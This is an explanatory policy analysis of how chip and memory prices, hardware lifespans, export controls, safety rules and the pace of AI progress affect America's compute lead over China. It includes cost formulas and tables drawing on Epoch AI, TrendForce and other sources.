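Safety rules for AI models don't affect how quickly anyone can build a data centre, but they could make training more expensive. The main American proposals would require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Astral Codex Ten estimates that these requirements would add about 1% to the cost of training, and that outside audits and tracking the location of chips might add another 1%. Together, these increases would reduce a tenfold compute lead to 9.8-fold.

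That estimate assumes that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion. If many frontier models need only about $100 million of chip time, as Kaplan's figure implies, then the $25 million Astral Codex Ten allows for testing is a quarter of the cost of a final run. But the final run is a small part of what a developer spends on research, so the whole research budget is a fairer comparison. Anthropic used 6% of its research compute for safety work in one week of July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Moving all of that safety compute to capabilities would gain the company about nine days.

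The table puts these effects on IFP's scale. Each row changes one thing and leaves the rest as it is now.

| Change | American compute lead | Effect on the lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months from compute alone |
| China pays American prices for buildings and power | 17.8 times | +0.5 months |
| Buildings and power become free in China | 13.4 times | −0.8 months |
| New safety rules cost American developers 2% of their compute | 15.7 times | −0.1 months |
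| American developers stop all safety work (6% of compute) | 17 times | +0.3 months |
| Chinese developers lose a fifth of their compute | 20 times | +1.0 months |
| All new American sites open a year late | 8 times | −3.3 months |

Losing a fifth of China's compute looks small compared with the loss Moonshot expects. Developers that depend heavily on rented chips would lose far more than average.

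Decisions about selling chips to China have much larger effects than any safety rule. In 2025, IFP projected that America would add ten times as much compute as China in 2026 if smuggling continued, but only about twice as much if Washington also allowed large chip sales. That difference is worth more than seven months on the same scale, although new chips would take time to outweigh those already installed. Astral Codex Ten notes that some prominent opponents of safety rules, such as the White House adviser David Sacks, cited the race with China while supporting such sales.

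The compute lead leaves room for safety measures that use a few per cent of compute, but it is a weaker guide to how long American developers could pause without losing their lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Qian quotes, writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Distillation and borrowed ideas have already offset part of the 13 months, so how long a pause could last depends on the lag between models. In November, Anthropic decided to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which fits within that lag.

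Anthropic wants tighter export controls and action against distillation to protect the American lead. It also has a commercial interest in these measures, because it competes with the Chinese companies they would restrain. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that a larger lead would make them more comfortable with slowing down, but none of them could say clearly how large it would have to be. Without a threshold, almost any Chinese advantage, even one of two weeks, can be a reason to delay regulation.

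## What changes if chip or memory prices fall?

If AI hardware halved in price everywhere, China's saving on buildings and power would grow from 12% of a data centre's annual cost to 18%, provided both countries used the same chips. That is still small beside the American lead in compute, and lower prices would not help companies that can't buy the chips. A price cut isn't imminent either. Memory was still getting more expensive in late 2026, and even in the pessimistic scenario from TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, memory prices rise or stay flat until the last quarter of 2027.

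### How the saving grows

China's saving of about $1.0 billion a year on a 1 GW site doesn't depend on what the servers cost. Cheaper servers simply make it a bigger part of a smaller bill. If hardware falls to a fraction *f* of its present price, the non-chip share of the American total rises from *s* to

$$s' = \frac{s}{s + (1-s)f}$$

and China's saving is that new share multiplied by its discount on non-chip costs.

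In Epoch AI's model, the non-hardware share of the total cost, *s*, is 0.294 today. If hardware prices halve, the share rises to 0.294 / (0.294 + 0.706 × 0.5), or 0.45, and China's 40% discount on non-hardware costs saves 18% of the total. With a starting share of 27%, the saving rises from 11% to 17% if hardware prices halve, and to 24% if they fall to a quarter of today's level, so the exact starting share hardly matters.

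The table also shows the cost of compute from a Chinese site equipped with Huawei's 950DT chips, as a multiple of the American cost. These multiples are based on Huawei's September 2026 price and the assumption that hardware prices would fall by the same proportion in both countries.

| Hardware price | American site, per year | China's saving, same chips | Huawei multiple, memory bandwidth | Huawei multiple, arithmetic |
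|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | $8.5 billion | 12% | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Three-quarters | $7.0 billion | 14% | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| Half | $5.5 billion | 18% | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| A quarter | $4.0 billion | 25% | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Free | $2.5 billion | 40% | 0.9 | 2.4 |

If chip or memory prices fall, the Huawei site's cost disadvantage shrinks a little, because expensive hardware is its biggest handicap. But hardware prices would have to fall by more than 95% before memory bandwidth cost the same in both countries. Arithmetic would still cost more at the Chinese site however far hardware prices fell, because its chips need four times the power for the same arithmetic and China's discount on buildings and electricity is only 40%.

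Cheaper hardware can raise the relative cost of using inefficient chips. If Huawei charged the same as Nvidia for each unit of arithmetic but its chips still needed four times the power, Chinese compute would cost 41% more than American compute at today's hardware prices. The gap would grow to 64% if hardware prices halved in both countries.

The formula also depends on hardware getting cheaper per megawatt, but each new Nvidia generation has cost more per megawatt, even though it delivers more compute per dollar. Foxconn's estimate implies about $32 billion of hardware for a 1 GW site with Vera Rubin racks, compared with about $25 billion for the GB200 site in Epoch AI's model. If non-chip costs stayed the same, China's saving would shrink to about 10%. New chip generations have therefore been making low construction costs slightly less important.

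### Margin, memory and manufacturing

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to 25 October 2026, so about 25 cents of each dollar customers spend on its products goes to production costs. High-bandwidth memory makes up 63% of component costs, which would put it at roughly 16 cents and all other manufacturing at 9 cents. The split is approximate because Nvidia's margin covers everything it sells.

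If Nvidia passed on only what it saved, halving the cost of memory would lower its chip prices by 8%, and halving all other production costs would lower them by less than 5%. If Nvidia kept the same percentage margin, halving the cost of memory would lower prices by 31%. A smaller margin could lower prices the most. If Nvidia cut its margin to 50% and production costs stayed the same, prices would halve.

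Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71 to 72% in the current quarter. The company's costs are rising while it honours old orders at agreed prices, so the lower margin does not come from price cuts. Nvidia plans new pricing for its next financial year, which starts in early 2027, to recover some of those costs, so customers will probably pay more before prices fall.

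Competition could eventually push chip prices down. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which lets them avoid Nvidia's markup. When an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to protect its market share from such chips, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, largely avoided the question.

Epoch AI's figures imply that if Nvidia sold its hardware at cost, electricity would rise from 7% of a site's annual cost to about 15%. Even free hardware would raise it only to 24%, below the 30% that Patel says it might reach if companies moved to custom chips and Nvidia's margins shrank. Patel puts energy at 10 to 15% of the cost of a computing cluster today, but his own H100 figures imply about 7%. His higher figures may include some of the equipment that delivers the power. If electricity did reach 30%, paying Ulanqab's price would save a site 11% of its annual cost instead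 of 2.6%.

Memory takes up more than 16 cents of each dollar in a data-centre budget, because owners also buy ordinary memory and storage for their servers and pay Nvidia's markup on the HBM. Patel said in March 2026 that the largest technology companies were spending about 30% of that year's capital spending on memory. By August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) put the figure at 47% for major cloud companies and forecast 68% for 2027.

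A 68% share for memory in these companies' 2027 capital spending is hard to believe. TrendForce expected their total capital spending to grow by 50% that year. For every $100 they spent in 2026, they would spend $150 in 2027, but spending on everything except memory, including buildings, power and processors, would fall from $53 to $48. That cut would come in a year when Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75%. TrendForce has since lowered its forecast of memory revenue for 2027, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026), though it still expects large growth.

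If all memory prices halved, markups included, China's saving on the up-front cost of Epoch AI's site with identical chips would grow from 12% to 14% using Patel's 2026 share for memory, and to 16% using TrendForce's.

### Memory prices in late 2026

DRAM is the working memory in phones, computers and servers, and HBM is stacked DRAM. Worldwide DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 369% in a year, while the amount of memory shipped rose only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The contract price of a standard 16-gigabit chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

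Production costs explain very little of the price of memory. Thomas reports in *Micron CEO Expects Memory Shortages to Worsen in 2028* that Micron, the largest American memory maker, had a gross margin of 86.8% in its latest quarter. Its prices could fall by almost three-quarters and still leave it a gross margin of 50%. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* forecasts that Micron and its two larger Korean rivals, Samsung and SK hynix, will make about $1.7 trillion in operating profit from DRAM between 2026 and 2028.

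Patel traces the memory shortage to 2023, when memory makers stopped building factories because they were losing money. He says they started again only after AI demand had pushed prices up. A factory takes about two years to build, so he expects no meaningful new space for chipmaking equipment until late 2027 or 2028.

On 18 November TrendForce forecast that ordinary DRAM prices would rise by 5 to 10% in the first quarter of 2027 and by 0 to 5% in each of the last two quarters, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Together, its quarterly ranges would leave prices 8 to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than a year earlier. Nine days later TrendForce published two scenarios, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫*. In the main scenario, prices level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from early 2028. In the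 pessimistic one, the fall starts in the last quarter of 2027 and steepens in 2028.

The Chinese broker GF Securities expects DRAM prices to halve in 2028, from $16 to $8 per gigabyte, within a range of 25 to 75% for the fall, according to TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028*. Even a 75% fall in all memory prices would raise China's saving to only 16 to 19%, on the same assumptions as before.

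Memory makers expect the shortage to last longer. Micron's chief executive said in November that supply would be even tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* reports that manufacturers have warned of a shortage until 2029 or 2030. The head of the computer maker Acer has accused them of exaggerating the shortage to protect their margins, though Acer, as a buyer, has an interest in saying so. TrendForce's view isn't settled either. Earlier in November, Bank of America had cited one of its analysts in suggesting that the industry might avoid a downturn in 2028.

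Long contracts will delay the effect of any fall in prices. Price caps now cover nearly half of DRAM purchases, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*, while many of Micron's contracts set minimum prices. Nvidia has promised to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, much of it memory, including $92 billion in its 2029 financial year. If those contracts fix the price, Nvidia's costs will fall well after market prices do. However, TrendForce expects flash storage to return to oversupply and get cheaper in 2027.

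Rents for older AI chips also point to a shortage. Patel estimates that if buyers could get as many new chips as they wanted, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would rent for about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. But in March 2026 he had seen AI companies sign two- and three-year deals at up to $2.40 an hour, when the chip's hourly cost was about $1.40. China's 12% saving would cut that cost by about 17 cents. While the shortage lasts, owning the chip matters far more than housing it cheaply. If rents fell towards cost, a 17-cent saving could determine which data centres made a profit.

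### How much memory China can add

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, had 9% of global DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5% a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). CXMT is now the world's fourth-largest producer and raised 66.6 billion yuan (about $10 billion) on the Shanghai stock exchange in July.

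The Chinese memory maker CXMT has three factories that can each process around 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) a month. Three more could take the total past 600,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimates 500,000 by 2028, or about 15% of world capacity. CXMT wants 30% of the market by 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030*). To reach that, it would have to double Morgan Stanley's 15% in two years without access to the most advanced chipmaking machines.

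This expansion consists mainly of ordinary DRAM, which can't replace HBM in a leading AI chip. A chip has limited edge space for connecting memory. By Patel's figures, a stack of the newest HBM moves about 2.5 terabytes a second through a given length of edge, while ordinary DRAM moves at most 0.13, about a twentieth as much.

No Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware. CXMT is reportedly making trial batches, and Huawei ships chips with HBM from a supplier it doesn't name. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to be processing 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, which looks optimistic given this, unless most of those wafers yield few usable stacks.

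### Does expensive memory hurt China more?

A South Korean securities analyst argues that expensive memory could make it harder for China to expand its use of AI (Wang, 2026, *High memory prices could slow China's AI push, analyst says*). Washington has not described high prices as a policy tool, so any slowdown they cause in China seems to be a side effect of the boom.

Some evidence supports the analyst. Chinese cloud companies began reducing their orders for server memory in the last quarter of 2026, and North American ones took most of what they gave up. American companies have far larger budgets and can outbid almost anyone. Huawei's chips also need more memory per unit of arithmetic. A 950DT site has about 2.6 times as much memory bandwidth as a GB200 site on that measure, so a rise in HBM prices adds more to the cost of Chinese arithmetic.

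However, price may not have caused the drop in orders. A cloud company that can't get AI chips doesn't need memory for the servers that would hold them, and TrendForce also lists the new American chip rules among the things that may weaken Asian demand.

High memory prices also bring a lot of money into China. CXMT made a net profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss in the same period of 2025. That profit equals about a fifth of what China's four largest technology investors are spending on infrastructure this year, and it helps pay for factories that could one day make HBM.

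High prices probably hurt Chinese AI developers more than American ones in the short run. They may help China over a longer period, because they are financing its memory industry while its rivals can't meet demand. A collapse in prices would reverse both effects.

### Who gets the lower price?

If prices fell for everyone, American companies would benefit too. If hardware prices halved and both countries used identical chips, Chinese developers' compute relative to that of American developers would rise by about 8%. On the Institute for Progress's scale for converting compute into lead time, that equals 11 days. If hardware fell to a quarter of its current price, the gain would equal 23 days.

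Almost all the benefit of a cut in Nvidia's prices would go to buyers outside China. Nvidia's revenue forecast assumes no sales of data-centre computing chips to China. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's Interim CEO Has a Tough Challenge* reports a US crackdown on shipments to South-East Asia. The crackdown also limits what Chinese companies can rent there. Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

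A fall in hardware prices would change the cost gap between the two countries much more if it reached only one country's buyers than if it reached both. If only American buyers got hardware at half price, the cost of memory bandwidth from a Huawei site would rise from 1.7 to 2.6 times the American cost, and the cost of arithmetic from 4.3 to 6.7 times. A smaller Nvidia margin, or a move by American companies to their own chips, would widen the gap in this way. If only Chinese buyers got half-price hardware, memory bandwidth would cost about the same in both countries, and arithmetic would cost 2.5 times as much in China.

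### When sites and power run short

Cheaper chips would also leave AI companies limited less by money and more by what they need to build and power data centres. Patel put American capacity additions at roughly 20 GW in 2026. Epoch AI's 1 GW site costs $38 billion up front, and would cost $25.5 billion if its hardware halved in price. The budget for 20 GW would then pay for about 30 GW, and developers would have to find land, transformers, electricians and grid connections for the extra 10 GW.

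American developers probably couldn't find more sites quickly. Competition for sites would raise their price, so non-chip costs would rise rather than stay fixed as they do in the formula. If hardware prices halved and American non-chip costs rose by 20% (an illustrative figure), the American site would cost $6.0 billion a year and an identical Chinese one $4.5 billion. China's saving would be 25%, compared with 18% if non-chip costs stayed fixed.

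Building speed would also matter more, because the number of finished sites, and no longer the number of chips, would determine how much compute a country could run. A six-month lead in construction would then be worth a great deal. A late site would not lose more money than it does now, though, because the idle chips would be cheaper and rents would probably be lower.

A worldwide glut of chips would slow the growth of American compute, because developers would run out of places to put them. The United States would reach that point long before China, which is still short of chips. The glut would do little for China unless Chinese companies could buy the chips or make their own. Patel doesn't expect a glut soon. He thinks chips will remain the main constraint for the rest of this decade, and suggests that the industry may catch up with demand by about 2035. He thinks the 10 to 15% of spending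 that goes on energy won't be worth worrying about until then.

### Chinese supply or weak demand

Chinese supply could lower the price of either ordinary DRAM or HBM, with very different results. A former president of the Taiwanese memory maker Nanya says that ten planned CXMT factories could push down DRAM contract prices in the medium term, according to EconoTimes' *China's Planned Fab Expansion May Weigh on DRAM Contract Prices* (2026). CXMT could do this without exporting much, because if it supplied more of China's own demand, foreign makers would have to sell that memory elsewhere.

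But ordinary DRAM would get cheaper for American buyers too. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron would also have a reason to move production from ordinary DRAM to HBM, which they can sell to Nvidia but, under US rules, not to China. CXMT's success in ordinary DRAM could therefore make more HBM available for American AI chips.

Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would help China far more than a general fall in hardware prices. It would lower the cost of Huawei's chips but not Nvidia's, and it would let Huawei make more chips. The extra chips would matter more than the lower price. On the Institute for Progress's scale, doubling Chinese developers' compute is worth a little over three months, while halving hardware prices everywhere is worth less than two weeks.

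Weak demand would lower prices without giving China more or better chips. TrendForce expects prices to fall in 2028 partly because demand may weaken. It thinks Nvidia may reduce its support for "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI chips. Nvidia's financial guarantees already expose it to losses of up to $118 billion. If neoclouds failed or merged, American spending on AI hardware would drop, and Chinese developers might then fall behind more slowly.

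TrendForce also names limited electricity and more cautious American data-centre policies after the midterm elections as possible reasons for a fall in prices. A fall for those reasons would mean that American companies wanted more chips but had nowhere to run them. China has the spare power and the builders to use those chips, so its infrastructure would be most valuable in this case, and export controls would do the most to stop China from using that advantage.

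## What changes if AI progress slows?

If AI progress slowed, China's cheap buildings and power would matter a little more. If servers stayed useful for seven years, instead of the five or so that Epoch AI's cost model implies, China's saving would rise from 12% to 14% of a data centre's annual cost. A long slowdown could help China far more by giving it time to build a complete chip industry. In late 2026, though, most measures show AI progress holding steady or speeding up.

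### Models, chips and revenue can slow separately

Slower progress in models would shrink the gap in ability between leaders and followers, even if the followers stayed the same number of months behind. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. A seven-month lag equals 8 points at the faster rate, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro, but would equal 3.5 points at the slower rate. With a smaller gap, customers would have less reason to pay extra for the newest American model, so developers would compete more on price, and a cheap place to run models would matter more.

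If chips improved more slowly, data-centre owners would replace their servers less often, so servers would cost less per year while buildings and electricity would cost the same. Huawei could also catch up with Nvidia on energy efficiency. Its newest cabinet needs four times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 to do the same arithmetic. If Nvidia's chips stopped improving and each Huawei generation halved the power needed, Huawei would match the GB200 in two generations and the newer Vera Rubin in about three. But Huawei's newest cabinet uses more power per 16-bit calculation than the system before it.

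If AI companies earned less revenue than expected, they would order fewer chips and data centres, and hardware prices and rents would probably fall. Owners of cheap sites cope best with falling rents, because they can charge less and still cover their costs. But a site full of inefficient chips isn't cheap per unit of compute, even if the building cost little.

A slowdown would also change how long hardware stays useful, lengthening that time if chips improve more slowly and shortening it if models do, because better models make existing chips more valuable. Patel points out that GPT-5.4 is better than GPT-4 and cheaper to run, so the same H100 now produces more output, and each piece of it is worth more. He therefore thinks an H100 is worth more today than three years ago.

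### Why long timelines might favour China

In a March 2026 podcast interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, summed up the argument as "fast timelines, the US wins; long timelines, China wins". "Timelines" means how long AI takes to become powerful enough to transform the economy. Dylan Patel broadly agreed, but said he didn't know what counted as fast. He also thought America could win without anyone building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work.

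Patel bases his case for fast timelines on revenue. In early 2026 Anthropic had revenue of about $20 billion a year. It spent $13 billion to $14 billion a year renting compute to serve its customers, and that equipment had cost about $50 billion. At the same ratio, ten times the revenue would need $500 billion of equipment, and Chinese companies have nothing close to that. Patel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to each grow from a little over 2 GW to 10 GW by the end of 2027. He also expected distillation to become harder for Chinese developers.

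If AI progress slows, the same spending could become a burden. American companies were investing nearly $1 trillion in data centres in 2026. If the returns were poor, they would have wasted much of that money, while China used the extra years to build a chip industry that needed no foreign suppliers.

China still makes all its fairly advanced chips (7- and 14-nanometre) with machines from the Dutch company ASML. These machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light to print circuits onto silicon. Patel is sure that China will be able to make DUV machines entirely on its own by 2030. His very rough guess is that it could make about 100 a year, compared with the hundreds that ASML makes now. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. He expects China to have working ones by 2030 but not to produce many. ASML took five to seven years to go from a working EUV machine to mass production,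 and at that pace China would get there between 2035 and 2037.

Patel doesn't forecast who will lead in 2035 because it is too uncertain. His argument also has a gap, because poor returns would slow American companies, but China would gain only if it kept investing through the same slump. Chinese AI companies couldn't pay for that from their own sales. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the six leading companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. The Chinese government would have to provide much of the money, as it may do anyway under the 2 trillion yuan plan that Bloomberg reported in June.

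Patel expects China to catch up because of its engineers, its willingness to spend and its effort to make every part of a chip at home. His argument does not rely on cheap construction.

### The "fast follow" plan

In 2025 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, described a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow". It would suit a world where advanced AI takes a long time to arrive. China works to match American chip production, which it expects to take about ten years. Until then it accepts weaker models, but uses smuggled chips and copied advances to stay one or two years behind America instead of four or five. Meanwhile it puts AI to work in factories, robots, drones and weapons faster than America does.

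Alexander's account comes mostly from personal conversations, so it may make separate policies look more like a single plan than they are. Public documents do support the part about putting AI to work. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026), a study from the research firm Rhodium Group, describes a 2025 government programme called "AI+". The programme sets a target for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% of the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2029, although nobody has clearly defined what those percentages measure.

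The plan makes sense only if a gap of a year or two stays tolerable. Alexander notes that if American models became superintelligent (far more capable than people) while Chinese ones were still approaching that level, a Chinese lead in drones and robots would count for much less. He infers that most Chinese decision-makers don't expect this. Some company founders are more ambitious. Alexander exempts Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek from this inference, and Goujon and colleagues report that Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), told his staff in July 2026 that the company was still pursuing AGI.

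So far, Chinese developers have done better than the plan requires, lagging by about seven months on average. Cheap data centres would help with the plan's last part, because millions of factories and offices using AI every day need a lot of inference. China would save no more per unit of compute than before, but it would make that saving on more units.

### Would the value move elsewhere?

Goujon and colleagues argue that American policy focuses too much on chips, cloud computing and frontier models. Chinese open-weight models are already turning AI models into a commodity, a product that buyers choose mainly on price. As that happens, Goujon and colleagues expect more of the profit and influence to come from the networks, machines and services that use AI.

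They score eight layers of the AI economy from 0 (dependent on others) to 4 (dominant), mostly by share of world production. They compare China with the "G7+", meaning the G7 countries, the rest of the European Union and six partners, including South Korea and Taiwan. They imagine two versions of 2035. In the one that is worse for America, called "Game Over", Washington alienates its allies and loosens its export controls, and power shortages limit American data centres.

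| Layer | G7+ now | China now | G7+ in 2035, "Game Over" | China in 2035, "Game Over" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Semiconductors | 3.2 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| AI models | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Connected devices | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Digital applications and services | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

Even in "Game Over", China is still behind the G7+ in chips and cloud infrastructure in 2035. It catches up the most in chips, where the gap shrinks from 2.6 points to 0.4. China's lead in energy grows from 0.3 points to 1.8. China is far ahead in devices such as drones and electric cars but far behind in software, so the scores only partly support Alexander's claim that China will probably dominate applications. Alexander himself says the Chinese advantage lies mainly in hardware.

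These scenarios are thought experiments, and their 2035 scores follow from their assumptions. Compute would still matter if models became commodities. Goujon and colleagues expect that as AI spreads, running models continuously will strain the supply of compute more than training them does, so reliable compute in large amounts becomes the decisive advantage. In that market, a 12% lower cost would help a Chinese operator that could get competitive chips. Without those chips, its compute would be expensive even though its building was cheap.

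Rhodium's study leaves open what effect a slowdown would have. It lists a cooling AI boom among the developments to watch because a pause might give China time to catch up and prepare its own technology for export.

### What longer-lived hardware does to the bill

Epoch AI calculates that its 1 GW American site would cost about $13 billion a year if the hardware lasted three years, and about $7 billion if it lasted seven. Non-chip costs are $2.5 billion a year in both cases. Their share of the total therefore rises from

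$$\frac{2.5}{13} \approx 19\% \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{2.5}{7} \approx 36\%$$

China saves about $1.0 billion a year on buildings, electricity and pay, however long the servers last. The last row of the table uses a 7% interest rate and a hardware life equal to the building's.

| Hardware life | American site, per year | Non-chip share | China's saving, same chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $13 billion | 19% | 8% |
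| About 5 years (Epoch AI's main case) | $8.5 billion | 29% | 12% |
| 7 years | $7 billion | 36% | 14% |
| 12 years | $5.6 billion | 44% | 18% |

Keeping hardware in use for seven years instead of five lowers its yearly cost by a quarter. A Chinese site using Huawei's chips would still pay about 1.6 times as much as an American site for memory bandwidth and 4.2 times as much for arithmetic.

Chips have already lasted longer than many investors expected. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the largest technology companies of understating their costs by $176 billion over three years because they assumed that chips stay useful for five or six years. But the cloud company CoreWeave has since signed a contract that runs into 2029 for Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. The price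 of renting an H100 also rose 35% between January and October 2026, according to a survey reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Every Nvidia chip in the survey was renting for 9 to 143% more than it would have if its value had fallen steadily over six years.

Old chips are holding their value mainly because buyers can't get enough new ones, not because chips have stopped improving, and that shortage could end. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), published on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, argues that resale prices could collapse if new chips arrive faster than buyers can absorb the old ones. It doubts that the second-hand market could handle the volume of Nvidia's data-centre sales, which were then just over $115 billion a year. Nvidia's total revenue has since reached that amount in a single quarter, so owners will have far more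 old hardware to sell in the early 2030s.

Scarce electricity also shortens the time a chip stays in use. According to CITP Blog, an owner with limited power can earn more by giving it to newer chips that do more work per watt. China has spare power, so Chinese owners have less reason to replace old or inefficient chips and could run them for longer. The price of electricity matters little to this decision. An A100 at full load uses about 8 cents of electricity an hour at Epoch AI's American price and 5 cents at Ulanqab's, so cheaper power would keep a chip in use only if the chip rented for almost nothing.

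American owners also have a reason to keep some old chips. Tom's Hardware reports that many older data halls supply only about 20 kilowatts per rack, while Nvidia's current racks need 120 to 140 kilowatts and liquid cooling. An owner who removed old A100 chips from such a hall would have to rebuild it before installing the current racks.

### What could stop China from benefiting

Longer-lived hardware would lower China's costs, but it would also prolong the American lead. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, and those chips would stay in service longer. If both countries installed the same fixed amount of compute each year from 2030, America's earlier lead would disappear completely in 2033 with chips that lasted three years, or in 2037 with chips that lasted seven.

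How long old chips last currently hardly affects either country's total computing power, because sales are growing so fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, chips more than three years old make up only about 6% of all compute ever sold. Their share would be much larger if sales levelled off, as they might in a slowdown.

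A slowdown could also leave China with buildings that nobody needs. Chinese construction costs about 45% less than American construction, so a Chinese facility costs more per megawatt in use than a full American one if it is less than about 55% full. Some sites in western China ran at 20 to 30% of capacity after the last building rush. An empty facility still costs less than one full of idle chips. On Epoch AI's figures, a 1 GW Chinese facility costs about $0.9 billion a year to own, compared with $6.0 billion for the hardware inside its American equivalent.

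Chip manufacturing matters more than either of these problems. China's AI chips for 2026 have the compute of about 1.1 million H100s, while Nvidia's have that of 23 million. If Nvidia's annual output stayed flat, Chinese makers would have to increase theirs by 40% a year to match it by 2035, which is ambitious but possible for an industry with strong state support. If Nvidia's output instead multiplied by 2.5 each year, theirs would have to multiply by 3.5. Nobody can sustain multiples like those for nine years, but the comparison shows why a slowdown in chip supply would help China much more than a slowdown in models alone.

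Qian thinks a slowdown wouldn't let China turn its extra electricity into useful compute, because it would still lack advanced chips and memory. This is compatible with Patel's view because Qian is writing about a deliberate pause, probably lasting months, and Patel about the years to 2035. Both expect chips to limit China until its own factories can supply them.

If those factories did succeed, China could fill its buildings with competitive chips, save perhaps 12 to 18% on each site through cheaper construction, and expand quickly on its spare power. Until then, low construction costs and spare power would help it little.

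### Is AI progress slowing?

The evidence from late 2026 mostly suggests that AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI puts progress since September 2024 at 14 points a year, more than twice the rate for models without reasoning. In a separate analysis, it found a clear acceleration on several measures at about the time reasoning models appeared. However, most of the tests cover programming and mathematics, and progress may have been slower on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

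Progress among publicly available models since then looks fast but fairly steady. The top score in Epoch AI's index rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150.0 in August 2025, and to 162.5 by June 2026, a rate of about 15 points a year in both periods.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic found that progress had accelerated further. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores for the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That estimate includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that without such internal models, one could argue that the pace hasn't changed.

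METR's overall estimate is a doubling, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Even the bottom of that range would be an acceleration. The index may exaggerate the improvement because its tasks are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

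METR also looked for anything that might stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of compute or data, and saw no evidence of a major obstacle. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation. Its evidence covers only one company and does not support reliable predictions about the 2030s.

Revenue isn't slowing either. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in the part of 2026 he covers. But revenue isn't profit, and a financial slowdown is easier to imagine than a technical one. Asianet Newsable reports that AI-related shares fell sharply in October as investors questioned whether data-centre companies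 with large debts would earn enough.

Chinese models have also kept improving quickly. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek's R1 scored 3 points below the best American model in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 5 points below in July 2026. The wider gap fits the idea that fast progress favours America, although the uncertainty in the scores is about as large as the change.

AI companies could also slow down by choice. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to do so. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

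ChinaTalk argues that if American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would slow down too rather than continue at full speed and take the lead. It compares Chinese developers, which rely on distillation and borrowed ideas, to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. If American developers held back each new model for six more months, Chinese developers would have to wait six more months to learn from it, so the gap might barely change. Limits on American developers' compute would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it.

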